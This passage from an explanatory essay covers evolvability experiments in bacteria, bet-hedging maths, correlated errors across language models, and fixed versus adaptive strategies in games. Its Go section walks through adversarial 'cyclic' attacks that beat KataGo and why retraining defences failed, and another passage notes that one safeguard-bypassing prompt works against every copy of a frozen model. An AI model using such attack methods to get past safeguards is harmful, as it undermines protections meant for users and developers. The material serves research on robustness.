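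Lenski's populations also included a lineage that eventually took over despite being less fit than its rivals at first. Woods and colleagues (2011) studied it by reviving frozen samples from an early stage of the population, knowing from later samples which lineage would win. When they let the eventual winners and losers evolve again from that stage, the winners repeatedly adapted faster, a result that *Parallel and Divergent Evolutionary Solutions* also recounts. The Scientist's *Evolvability, observed* quotes an outside biologist, Michael Desai, who called it one of the first systematic demonstrations of selection for evolvability. The winners still needed luck, because the more evolvable lineage would have vanished if the losers had taken over a little sooner.

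In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) removed much of that luck by making whole lineages compete. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can gain or lose the ability to make cellulose. Cells that make it form a mat on the surface of the liquid, where cells that do not make it can then live. Each lineage had to evolve from one form to the other and back again, with six days for one change and three for the other. The researchers founded every round from a single colony of the required form. If a lineage failed to produce one, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage.

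There were four groups of eight lineages. One group died out. In two others, a mutator took over, with a genome-wide mutation rate 300 to 350 times normal. In the fourth, the general mutation rate did not change, but one short stretch of a single gene came to mutate about 10,000 times as often as before.

That gene works as a switch. While it functions, the cell makes no cellulose. The cell sometimes makes an extra copy of a seven-letter DNA sequence near the gene's start by mistake. A cell reads genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and turn it off. Losing the extra copy turns it on again. The more copies there are in a row, the more often the cell adds or loses one by mistake, and the more easily the gene turns on or off.

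Selection acts only on present benefits, but it could produce this switch because every step towards it helped a cell reach the form it needed at the time. Earlier mutations had damaged the gene, and later ones made up for the damage by raising its activity, eventually to 30 times the original level. Highly active genes are more prone to copying errors, so the gene's higher mutation rate arose as a side effect. Lineages that acquired it then outlasted the others. Cells with the first doubled sequence were about five times as likely to survive the next change as cells that had reached the same form in another way. Once such mutations became common, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per change.

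How much flexibility evolved depended on how quickly conditions changed. In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues used smaller populations and allowed only 24 hours for each change. Most lineages made the first change by dropping their extra copy of the sequence, and all of these failed to make the second. The lineages that lasted had made the first change by adding copies. By the tenth change, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

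*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, presents the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve. The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but the refined switch arose in only one of four groups, and under rules that few natural populations face. Disease-causing bacteria, many of which carry similar switches, probably come closest to facing them, because the immune system attacks these bacteria repeatedly.

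Paul Rainey said in the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". That appearance depends on repetition. The bacteria had been through the same two changes dozens of times, and they would have been unprepared for a third kind. A population that gets better at adapting to one kind of change may even get worse at adapting to another. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* reports that Lenski's bacteria had become less able to evolve resistance after 50,000 generations without antibiotics.

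### A stable core with flexible parts

Both the mutators and the lineage with the switch became more evolvable, but the mutators did so by copying their whole genome less accurately, while the switch did not affect the rest of the genome. The switch also let the lineage make the required change early, which left more of each round for adapting in other ways. Of the cells that lost their cellulose through the switch, 21% had also picked up other mutations, compared with 6% of those that lost it by another route, and at least some of these extra mutations were useful.

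Many bacteria have some genes that change more readily than others. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024) note in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* that mutations tend to be more frequent in genes for proteins on the outside of the cell, which face a changing environment. The machinery for copying DNA doesn't need this variety, and most changes to it would be disastrous.

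Stable parts can also make change elsewhere easier. When a limb bone becomes longer over generations, muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it as each embryo develops, so the lineage doesn't need separate mutations to change them. In another of Waddington's experiments, flies that he treated with ether grew a second pair of wings in place of the small balancing organs behind the first. After repeated selection, their descendants grew the extra wings without ether. The interview *Beyond Darwin* attributes this to the removal of whatever had been suppressing the extra wings. The flies could already build a wing and only had to do it in a second place.

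Robustness also helps at the level of single molecules. If a protein folds so securely that it still works after most single mutations, different members of the population can carry different mutations without harm, and some will be only one mutation away from a useful new form. In one experiment, populations of RNA enzymes with a lot of this hidden variation adapted six times faster to a new chemical environment than populations with little, according to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*. In another, strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein made it fold better, and it then evolved a new colour more quickly. A protein that folds well can presumably tolerate a mutation that changes its colour but weakens its structure.

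More robustness gives access to more traits only up to a point. Tawfeeq and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up network of genotypes that all produce the same trait. With three genotypes in the network, two traits are within one mutation's reach, including the shared one. With five genotypes there are four, and with seven there are still four, because the added genotypes lead only to traits that were already within reach. If almost no mutation had any effect, selection would have almost nothing to act on.

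Selection can favour stability where the same solution keeps working, and flexibility where the same kinds of change keep coming back.

### Lines of frozen models

Each lineage of Barnett's bacteria survived because the next cell differed from the last, not because the bacteria learned how to switch. A frozen model can belong to a highly evolvable line in the same way, because the developer replaces it with a different model.

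Whether frozen models can keep up then depends on how often they are replaced. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, each up to date at release. After any change in what customers need, the latest model is out of date for at most two months. If their needs change once a year, the developer's models serve them well for at least ten months out of twelve. If their needs change every week, the latest model is nearly always out of date. No realistic release cycle would fix that, so the adaptation would have to happen somewhere closer to the user.

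The capacity to change could come from a few flexible parts, such as Copilot's memory of a project, around a stable core. A bad entry in that memory affects one project, whereas a bad update to shared weights could impair many skills for every user, much as faulty DNA repair puts a mutator's whole genome at risk.

Identical copies are a weakness, however, because they count as one type and give selection nothing to choose between. They resemble the inbred line of flies in which extra veins never began to appear without heat. A varied population of flies can adapt through selection on the variation it already has, but a developer has to supply new variation, for instance by training several candidate models and keeping the best.

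Unlike the bacteria, a developer can plan ahead. It can prepare a model for a law that takes effect next year, whereas the bacteria could only adapt to changes like those they had already been through. It can also keep funding a promising design that is losing to its rivals, just as the eventual winners in Lenski's experiment lost at first. How far ahead it can plan depends on its forecasts and its money. A developer that must sell this year's model to pay for next year's is under much the same pressure as the bacteria, because anything it hopes to offer later depends on competing successfully now.

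## Can a mixture of fixed types survive change without learning?

A population can also cope with change by containing several fixed types. Suppose an annual plant comes in two types. Type A doubles its numbers in a wet year and shrinks to 0.4 of them in a dry year, while type B does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Either type on its own will die out, even though it multiplies its numbers by an average of $(2+0.4)/2=1.2$ a year.

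This happens because yearly growth factors multiply. A wet year and a dry year together leave type A with $2\times0.4=0.8$ of its original numbers, whichever comes first, so it shrinks by about 11% a year. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean, which for $n$ years is the $n$th root of the product of the yearly factors, here $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.894$. The ordinary average of 1.2 is also correct, but it depends on rare runs of wet years. After 20 years, the expected size of a type A population is 38 times its starting size. But with ten wet years and ten dry ones, only 11% of the starting population remains, and about three populations in four end up smaller than they began.

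Steadier results can therefore be better than a higher average. *Adaptive noise* (Viney and Reece, 2013) compares an individual that has 10, 30, 50 and 30 offspring in four breeding seasons with one that has 15, 29, 42 and 29. The first has more on average (30 against 28.75), but the second has the higher geometric mean (27.0 against 25.9).

Suppose that every plant, whatever its own type, produces seeds that are half A and half B. Each year half the population doubles and the other half shrinks to 40% of its size, so the total grows by 20%. No plant learns or predicts the weather, and half the seeds are always the wrong type for that year. Bet-hedging usually lowers the arithmetic average of yearly growth, but it doesn't in this symmetrical case.

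### Copying last year's winner

A learner might instead make only the type of seed that did well last year. If each year resembles the last with probability $q$, its long-run growth factor is $2^q\times0.4^{1-q}$. This exceeds 1.2 only when

$$q>\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 5}\approx0.68.$$

If learning also reduces growth by 5%, the threshold rises to about 0.71. (The earlier thresholds for lifetime learning left out this risk.)

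The learner does badly at lower values of $q$ because it gives all its seeds to last year's winner, even though last year's weather is then a weak clue to this year's. It could instead keep a mixture and use last year's weather to adjust the shares. The best share for last year's winner is $1.5q-0.25$ until $q$ reaches 5/6, and 100% from there on. With $q=0.7$ the share is 80%, and the population grows by 30% a year, compared with 23% for the learner that plants only last year's winner and 20% for the even mixture. With $q=0.6$ the gain over the even mixture is only about two percentage points, which could disappear if learning itself slowed growth modestly.

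Mistakes can produce the same hedge by accident. If every plant tries to copy last year's winning type but one in five independently gets it wrong, 80% of the seeds are of that type, which is the best share for $q=0.7$. This only helps if individuals make their mistakes independently. *A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments* (Cheong, Tan and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes a model in which selection sometimes favours less accurate sensors.

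### Kelly betting

Gamblers who keep reinvesting their winnings face the same problem. In 1956 John Kelly showed that if they spread all their money across the horses in a race, their wealth grows fastest in the long run when the share on each horse equals its probability of winning. Putting everything on the favourite gives a higher expected return if the odds are good enough, but it eventually ruins them.

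The plant's bets are less extreme, because a wrong seed still leaves 0.4 of a plant on average. Its best growth rate, for $q$ between 1/6 and 5/6, is

$$\ln 2.4 - H(q),\qquad H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

where $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable next year is given this one. Every reduction in unpredictability adds the same amount to the growth rate. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, found a similar link in a model with continuous growth and switching, though there the benefit of extra information diminished as the population gained more of it.

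To use the formula, the plant's lineage needs a good estimate of $q$. Five consecutive years of the same weather could suggest that the weather never changes. Fleig and Balasubramanian (2023), in *Playing it safe*, recommend pulling such estimates towards a safer value when data are scarce. If the pull towards 0.5 has the weight of five observations, five repeats give an estimate of 0.75 instead of 1, and the plant still commits an eighth of its seeds to a change in the weather. Fleig and Balasubramanian showed that bacteria which switch type at random would grow faster if they hedged in this way. A simple mixture can therefore beat a more elaborate strategy that relies on too little experience.

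### Random switching against sensing

An organism could also look for direct signs of present conditions. In 2005 Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared organisms that sense a change and respond to it with organisms that switch type at random. In their model, sensing reduces growth by $c$ at all times. For the simple case in which all conditions last equally long on average and are equally good for the type that suits them, sensing wins only if

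$$c<\frac{1}{\tau}\left[1+\ln\frac{\Delta\tau}{2}-\ln\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{H_m}\right)+I_{\text{env}}\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the average time between changes, $\Delta$ is the difference in growth rate between the right type and a wrong one, and $H_m$ is the rate at which organisms switch once they sense a change. $I_{\text{env}}$ measures uncertainty about which condition comes next.

Suppose $\Delta$ and $H_m$ are both 1 per day and there are only two conditions, so that $I_{\text{env}}$ is zero. If conditions last 10 days on average, sensing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the growth rate by less than 0.19 per day. If they last 100 days, the limit falls to 0.04. An organism has to maintain its sensor every day but benefits only when conditions change, so random switching does best when change is rare. Uncertainty about which condition comes next favours sensing, so if four next conditions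 are equally likely, the limit for 100 days rises to 0.056.

The best rate of random switching matches the rate at which the environment changes. When a condition lasts 100 days on average, about 1% of individuals should leave the type suited to it each day. Natural selection can set this rate over many generations, so no individual has to know it. The derivation assumes that each condition lasts long enough for the population to settle before the next change, so it doesn't cover very rapid change.

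Sensing and hedging can also work together. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy et al., 2012) models organisms that can enter a protected but slower-growing state. When many signals are false alarms, growth in the model is highest if only some individuals respond to each signal, and the best proportion of responders rises as signals become more reliable. When stress sometimes comes without warning, growth is highest if some individuals protect themselves without a signal.

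Real cells do something like this. *E. coli* living on glucose makes very little of the protein that brings lactose into the cell, and the amount varies randomly between cells. According to the laboratory study *Single-Cell Dynamics Reveals Sustained Growth during Diauxic Shifts*, some cells can therefore respond to lactose at once, while the others respond slowly. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* describes a similar strategy in yeast mutants that vary in how strongly they turn on their genes for using maltose.

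### Bacteria that evolved to switch

Hubertus Beaumont, Paul Rainey and colleagues showed in 2009 that random switching can evolve from scratch. They moved 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the species in Barnett's later experiment, back and forth between still and shaken broth every three days. At each move, they started the next round from a single colony that looked different from the type that had founded the previous round. A line could continue only if it produced a different type.

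Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) report in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* that switching types appeared in two of the 12 lines after eight rounds. Cells of these types randomly gained or lost a thick outer capsule, which changed how their colonies looked. In the switching type they analysed, the last of nine mutations caused the switching. That mutation didn't raise the general mutation rate, and the cells could then switch without any further change to their DNA.

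The result is good evidence that random switchers can take over from cells that rely on new mutations, but the rules were unusually favorable to the switchers. Because each round was founded from one colony, a line lost nothing by producing many unsuitable cells. Selection also depended more on looking different than on being well suited to the broth. Rainey and colleagues thought these two rules explained the result but acknowledged that the experiment did not prove it. In later simulations, initially rare switchers could spread even if they grew more slowly and the rules were less strict. Experiments on yeast bear more directly on how often cells should switch. *Hysteresis Can Grant Fitness in Stochastically Varying Environment* (Friedman, McCarthy and Rachinskii, 2014) recounts that researchers adjusted the cells' switching rates and got results that agreed with a model of when switching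 helps.

### Something has to restore the mixture

The mixture of plants survives only because each generation restores it. Imagine a population that starts with 100 plants of each type and has a wet year followed by a dry one. If the types breed separately, A goes from 100 to 200 to 80 and B from 100 to 40 to 80, leaving 160 plants. If every plant makes both kinds of seed, the 240 plants left after the wet year produce 120 of each type, and these become 288 plants after the dry year. If the types always bred separately, both would die out in the long run, even though one of them is suited to each year's weather.

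Restoring the mixture means moving resources from the type that has just done well to the one that has just done badly. If this happens only every second year, the population still grows by about 14% a year. Friedman and colleagues also found in simulations that a population grew faster when organisms could move from the worse type to the better one than without such movement. When organisms stopped growing for a while after each switch, and the environment varied randomly, it was best to switch only after large changes.

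The mixture also protects only against risks that everyone shares. Suppose the plants live in two fields with independent weather, and their seeds spread evenly over both each year. Type A alone then grows by 3.6% a year, because a dry year in one field often coincides with a wet year in the other. With very many independent fields, it would grow by almost 20% a year. Arnoldini and colleagues calculate growth across separate patches in the same way.

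### A set of frozen models

A company could use two frozen AI models like the two types of plant. Suppose one department uses a model that suits a booming market and another uses a model that suits a slump, and their budgets grow and shrink by the same factors as the plants. If each department can spend only what it earns, both budgets eventually disappear. If the company pools the income and divides it equally every year, the total grows by 20% a year without any change to the models or the rule for dividing the money.

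Buyers left to themselves may do the opposite and move to whichever model did best last year. That is the all-in learner's strategy, which works only if conditions tend to last. But a developer can store an unpopular model's weights at little expense and bring the model back later, which can't be done with a type of plant that has died out.

Many uses of AI don't need this kind of hedge. A firm that asks a model thousands of unrelated questions a day is like a plant with seeds in thousands of fields, because its good and bad luck largely cancel out. If mistakes don't compound, the firm should use the model with the best average performance. Hedging matters when one kind of failure could affect most of the firm's work at once, as when a change in the law makes all its standard contracts wrong.

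A router can do better than a fixed split if it can tell which model suits each request. The router then acts as a sensor, and it can be frozen too. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that matching models to requests is hard. The most successful of four routers tested on a pool of 15 models captured only about 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, a result that chance could explain. A language model acting as the router chose the best overall model every time. The wording of a question gave little indication of which model would answer it correctly.

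### Models that fail together

The two types of plant complement each other perfectly because one does well whenever the other does badly. If their good years were independent, the even mixture would grow by only 3.6% a year, and if they always coincided, it would shrink by 11% a year, just like either type alone. Growth stops when both types do well or both do badly in about 62% of years, a correlation of only 0.24. Even when their good years never coincide, a third kind of year can harm both types. If a flood cuts both to 40% of their numbers, and floods come more often than about one year in six, the mixture dies out.

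Real models often fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The plant's limit of 0.24 depends on invented growth factors, so it is not a threshold for real models, but any mixture would gain little at a correlation of 0.77.

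Some of this agreement may come from the questions, just as two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two sets of results, including the one with the 60% figure, and allowed for how hard each question was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed to agree slightly less than expected. But the method can also hide real similarity. When the comparison included only OpenAI's models, their shared mistakes made the questions look hard, so the models seemed independent. Adding more varied models made the similarity visible again.

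For a buyer choosing among existing models, this dispute matters less than how often all the models fail on the same question. If that happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, then, as Chen points out, no router or vote that picks one of their answers can be right more than $1-\beta$ of the time. Across 67 models tested on competition mathematics problems, the best model was right 83.6% of the time and all of them were wrong 5.2% of the time, so perfect routing would reach 94.8%. For each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions that Chen compared, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the answer choices, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Newer models will have lower failure rates, but the $1-\beta$ limit applies to any set of models.

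Voting among models often gives worse results than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A buyer who can check answers, for example by running tests on code, could get much closer to 98.4% by trying several models and keeping an answer that passes.

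Variety does help when the models are about equally good. In one of Chen's comparisons, combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify complementary models in a set of 38. They measured how similar two models' writing was by compressing it together, since similar texts compress to a smaller size. Even the fifth of pairs with the least similar writing failed together more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the fifth with the most similar writing. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a system's results.

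Shared training is a likely reason that models resemble each other. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the hypothesis that systems built on the same data or the same base model tend to fail the same people. Kim's finding about shared architectures supports this hypothesis, but it is only a correlation. The stage of training at which the similarity arises also matters. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a small model that had finished pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and trained it further on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for metaphors about time, the model still compared it most often to a river, in 48% of its answers. The model adopted the food comparison only after they repeated that example five to seven times.

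That experiment was about one model's metaphors, not errors shared by several models. But it suggests that a developer who wants varied models should vary their pretraining, because light retraining of a single base may leave its habits in place. This would cost much more than making several versions of one model, since pretraining is the expensive part.

Even models with very different designs can have the same gap in their knowledge. If their training data all end in the same month, none of them will have information about a tax law that passes the following summer. Dividing questions about that law differently among the models won't help until someone gives them the text.

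## What happens to a fixed strategy when its rivals adapt to it?

The weather does not depend on what plants do. Wet years do not become rarer when plants that thrive in them become common, so a mixture of seeds that worked in the past can go on working. Parasites are different, because the most common type of plant offers them the most food. A parasite that evolves to attack that type will spread, so the plant's success causes it to decline. Business rivals, fraudsters and opponents in a game also respond to what others do.

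Biologists call one version of this idea the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Its premise, according to Lively (2009) in *Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex*, is that parasites rapidly evolve to infect whichever host genotypes are common. Rare genotypes then have an advantage until they become common themselves.

The hypothesis is one explanation for sex, which otherwise looks wasteful. A female that reproduces alone does not need to produce sons, so her descendants should soon outnumber those of a female that mates. But her offspring are nearly identical, and a parasite that can infect one can infect them all. Mating shuffles the parents' genes and produces offspring that the parasite has not yet adapted to.

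In 2011, Levi Morran and colleagues exposed populations of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that can either fertilise its own eggs or mate with a male, to the lethal bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. Some populations faced the same stock of bacteria in every generation, while others faced bacteria that evolved along with them. Worms that could only fertilise themselves survived the unchanging bacteria but died out against the evolving ones. Worms that had to mate survived both. In populations that could do either, mating became more common against the evolving bacteria, and males disappeared when the bacteria did not evolve, according to the review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*.

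As in Barnett's experiment, the lineages that kept up did so through variation between generations. The result therefore suggests that unchanging lineages fall behind, but it provides little evidence about individuals that cannot learn.

The effect also depends on the parasite. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) notes that theory predicts the effect only for parasites that do severe harm. In two experiments with another bacterium, *B. thuringiensis*, coevolution made males rarer, the opposite of Morran's result. *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* attributes this to a difference in how well the two sexes defend themselves.

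A popular frozen model resembles a very common genotype. Anyone who finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards can use it against every copy, until the developer changes the model or the filters around it. The more people use the model, the more worthwhile it is to look for such a prompt.

### A strategy that no rival can learn to beat

Some fixed strategies have nothing for a rival to adapt to. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winner of each round takes a point from the loser. A player who picks each of the three throws at random with probability 1/3 will beat, tie with and lose to any given throw equally often. Whatever the opponent throws, the opponent's expected score is

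$$\tfrac13(+1)+\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac13(-1)=0.$$

The opponent can study every previous round and even know the player's exact method, but the next throw is still independent of all earlier ones. The expected score is therefore zero in that round and over any number of rounds.

The same argument covers every two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. The minimax strategy is the $x$ that achieves

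$$v=\max_x\min_y u(x,y).$$

The inner minimum already accounts for the opponent's most damaging reply. A player who sticks to this strategy therefore averages at least $v$ per round (zero in a fair game), however clever or well informed the opponent is.

A learner can exploit even small departures from the minimax strategy. If a player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always throws paper gains 0.1 points per round on average. An edge this small is hard to distinguish from luck at first, and it takes nearly 300 rounds for the opponent's expected winnings to reach twice their typical random variation. The bias matters little for a person who plays ten rounds, but if a system plays millions, someone will probably notice it.

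Random tax audits work on a similar principle. If a frozen model flags every expense claim above $10,000, people will learn to claim $9,999, but if an office audits claims at random, there is no threshold to discover. Suppose a false claim brings in $1,000 when nobody checks it and leads to a $9,000 fine when somebody does. Auditing slightly more than 10% of claims then makes cheating lose money on average, no matter how many times the cheat has tried before.

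A fixed minimax strategy can be safe from learners and still finish behind them if weak opponents are common. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws at random breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock, while a learner soon wins every round by throwing paper. In a tournament with all three, the learner would finish first even though it only breaks even against the random player.

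### Poker, and what a third player changes

Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that rock-paper-scissors is unusual in this respect. In more complicated games, a minimax strategy will beat an opponent who makes mistakes, even if it isn't designed to exploit those mistakes. This is part of why poker programs did so well without adjusting to their opponents.

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em without adjusting to their habits. It worked out its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself for eight days, and during each hand it searched for better moves in the situation it was in. Brown and Sandholm chose not to have it adapt to its opponents because a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself, since the opponent may change tactics at any moment. The methods available at the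 time for exploiting opponents also needed far more hands than a human would.

The second obstacle has since become smaller, at least in miniature forms of poker. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that uses the history of earlier hands to exploit weak opponents. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and Leduc hold'em, which uses six, the agent won significantly more from deliberately flawed players and held up well against equilibrium strategies.

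Pluribus had no guarantee like the one in rock-paper-scissors, because it faced five opponents. With more than two players, what one player loses through a mistake may go to any of the others, and two players can both gain from a third player's losses. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two takes a point from each of them. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and none can gain by changing alone. But if Ann chooses at random while Bob always shows heads and Carl always shows tails, she matches one of them and loses a point every round.

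Bob and Carl need no agreement to end up there. As long as Carl shows tails and Ann is random, Bob averages +0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails. Likewise, as long as Bob shows heads, Carl averages +0.5 with tails and −0.5 with heads. Two learners could drift into this pattern by repeating what has worked. Ann's equilibrium strategy no longer protects her, but learning wouldn't help her either, because she loses whichever side she shows.

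Strategies from different equilibria may also fail to form an equilibrium when combined. In Brown and Sandholm's example, each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

The case for Pluribus therefore rests on its results over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. Those results are strong evidence that good human players can't quickly find a way to beat it, but much weaker evidence that a program with unlimited time to practise against it couldn't.

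### Searching a Go program for weaknesses

Go programs have faced opponents that adapt to them. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an unbeatable strategy exists, but nobody knows what it is. The best programs play far better than any human, but they are not close enough to that strategy to be safe from such opponents.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their attacker repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo would respond to any position. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go badly. It won by luring KataGo into a serious blunder, usually one in which KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group and KataGo doesn't detect that the attacker is about to capture the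 whole ring. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never practised against, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from these "cyclic" attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the retrained KataGo and two other defences. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But a slightly modified attacker won 92% of games after further training with 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

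A different attacker exploited a new flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. That attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that are enough for superhuman play. More search reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them. The December 2023 version lost 65% of games to a cyclic attack at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The May 2024 version, trained on that attack, lost 56% of games to a new cyclic attacker at 65,536 positions per move.

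For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues had attacker and defender take turns learning for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, so it had not forgotten how to counter them. Still, a newly trained attacker using less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of games against it when the defender searched 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but it also lost to cyclic attacks.

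These results show weaknesses in both frozen and learning systems. A frozen opponent is a convenient target because the attacker can try thousands of ideas on it, and whatever works will keep working. The defender in the nine-round experiment was learning, but too narrowly, and rapid updates are of limited use if each one covers only the last attack. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to avoid the cyclic trap. The networks saw huge numbers of examples and still missed variants that look almost the same to a human.

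The newest network in those tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not describe the programs of late 2026. More recent evidence is only anecdotal. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The player makes chaotic moves, and the program follows along until its position collapses. Ke said this can work even when the player gives the program a nine-stone head start. The method sounds much like the earlier attacks, and his remarks suggest that top players think the weakness can still be exploited.

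A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one. This is weaker evidence of a flaw, because Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports the handicap, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts it at about 17 points. After losing badly in the first game, Shin chose an opening that used up much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move. Shin adapted well between games, but protecting a lead is different from finding a blunder he could exploit from an even start.

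In other games, as in Go, strong agents can be vulnerable to an opponent that adapts to them. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for a card game, Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a learner trained to beat them, though each defence was tested this way only once. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained attacker eventually beat the agents from every method tried, but that agents trained against a range of opponents were harder to beat. Human players could also win fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

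Comparing two AI systems on a benchmark gives a buyer something like the head-to-head score. That may be enough if nobody has a reason to attack the system, but it could be quite misleading for a spam filter or a model that screens loan applications.

### Winning by refusing to adapt

Rivals that learn can threaten a fixed player, but learning also makes them vulnerable, because others can choose what they learn, as when users teach a model bad habits. In games that are not zero-sum, a player can even profit from being predictable.

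Suppose two bakeries serve one town. Each morning they decide how much bread to bake, and the price of a loaf is $12 minus $1 for every hundred loaves the two bake in total. Ignoring costs, their daily incomes are as follows, with the first bakery's listed first.

| | Second bakes 300 | Second bakes 400 |
|---|---|---|
| First bakes 400 | $2,000, $1,500 | $1,600, $1,600 |
| First bakes 600 | $1,800, $900 | $1,200, $800 |

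Suppose two bakeries compete. Whether the second bakes 300 loaves a day or 400, the first earns more by baking 400 than 600. If both adjust, they settle on 400 loaves and earn $1,600 each. If the first instead bakes 600 every day and never changes, the second learns that it earns $900 by baking 300 loaves and only $800 by baking 400, so it cuts back to 300. The first bakery then earns $1,800, twice as much as the one that learned.

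The second bakery is right to adjust, since $900 is the most it can get from those two choices. Its problem is that the first can count on it to adjust. But the first has to be able to wait. If the second takes 10 days to cut back, the first gives up $400 a day for those 10 days and gains $200 a day afterwards, so it comes out ahead only after 30 days.

A frozen system gains from commitment only if it has committed to the right action and its rivals adjust. If the first bakery had fixed its output at 300, the second would have baked 400, and the first would have earned only $1,500. If both had fixed their output at 600, the price would have fallen to zero and neither would have earned anything.

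Economists call the most a player can get in this way the Stackelberg value, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with a leader and a follower. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes it as the highest average payoff from fixing one action for the whole game. That action can be a random mixture of choices. If the first bakery bakes 600 loaves on slightly more than half of days, chosen at random, and 400 on the rest, the second still does best with 300, and the first averages almost $1,900.

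### How much can a learner lose?

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how far this goes when the learner is reasonably good. They measured a learner's regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the single best action throughout, given what the opponent did. Over $T$ rounds this is

$$\text{Regret}=\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a_t,b_t),$$

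where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the opponent's and the learner's actions in round $t$, and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a player can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The player keeps playing its committed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has one clearly best reply. It can't beat the Stackelberg value in a zero-sum game, where that value equals the minimax value, or when the learner has only two actions, as in the bakery example.

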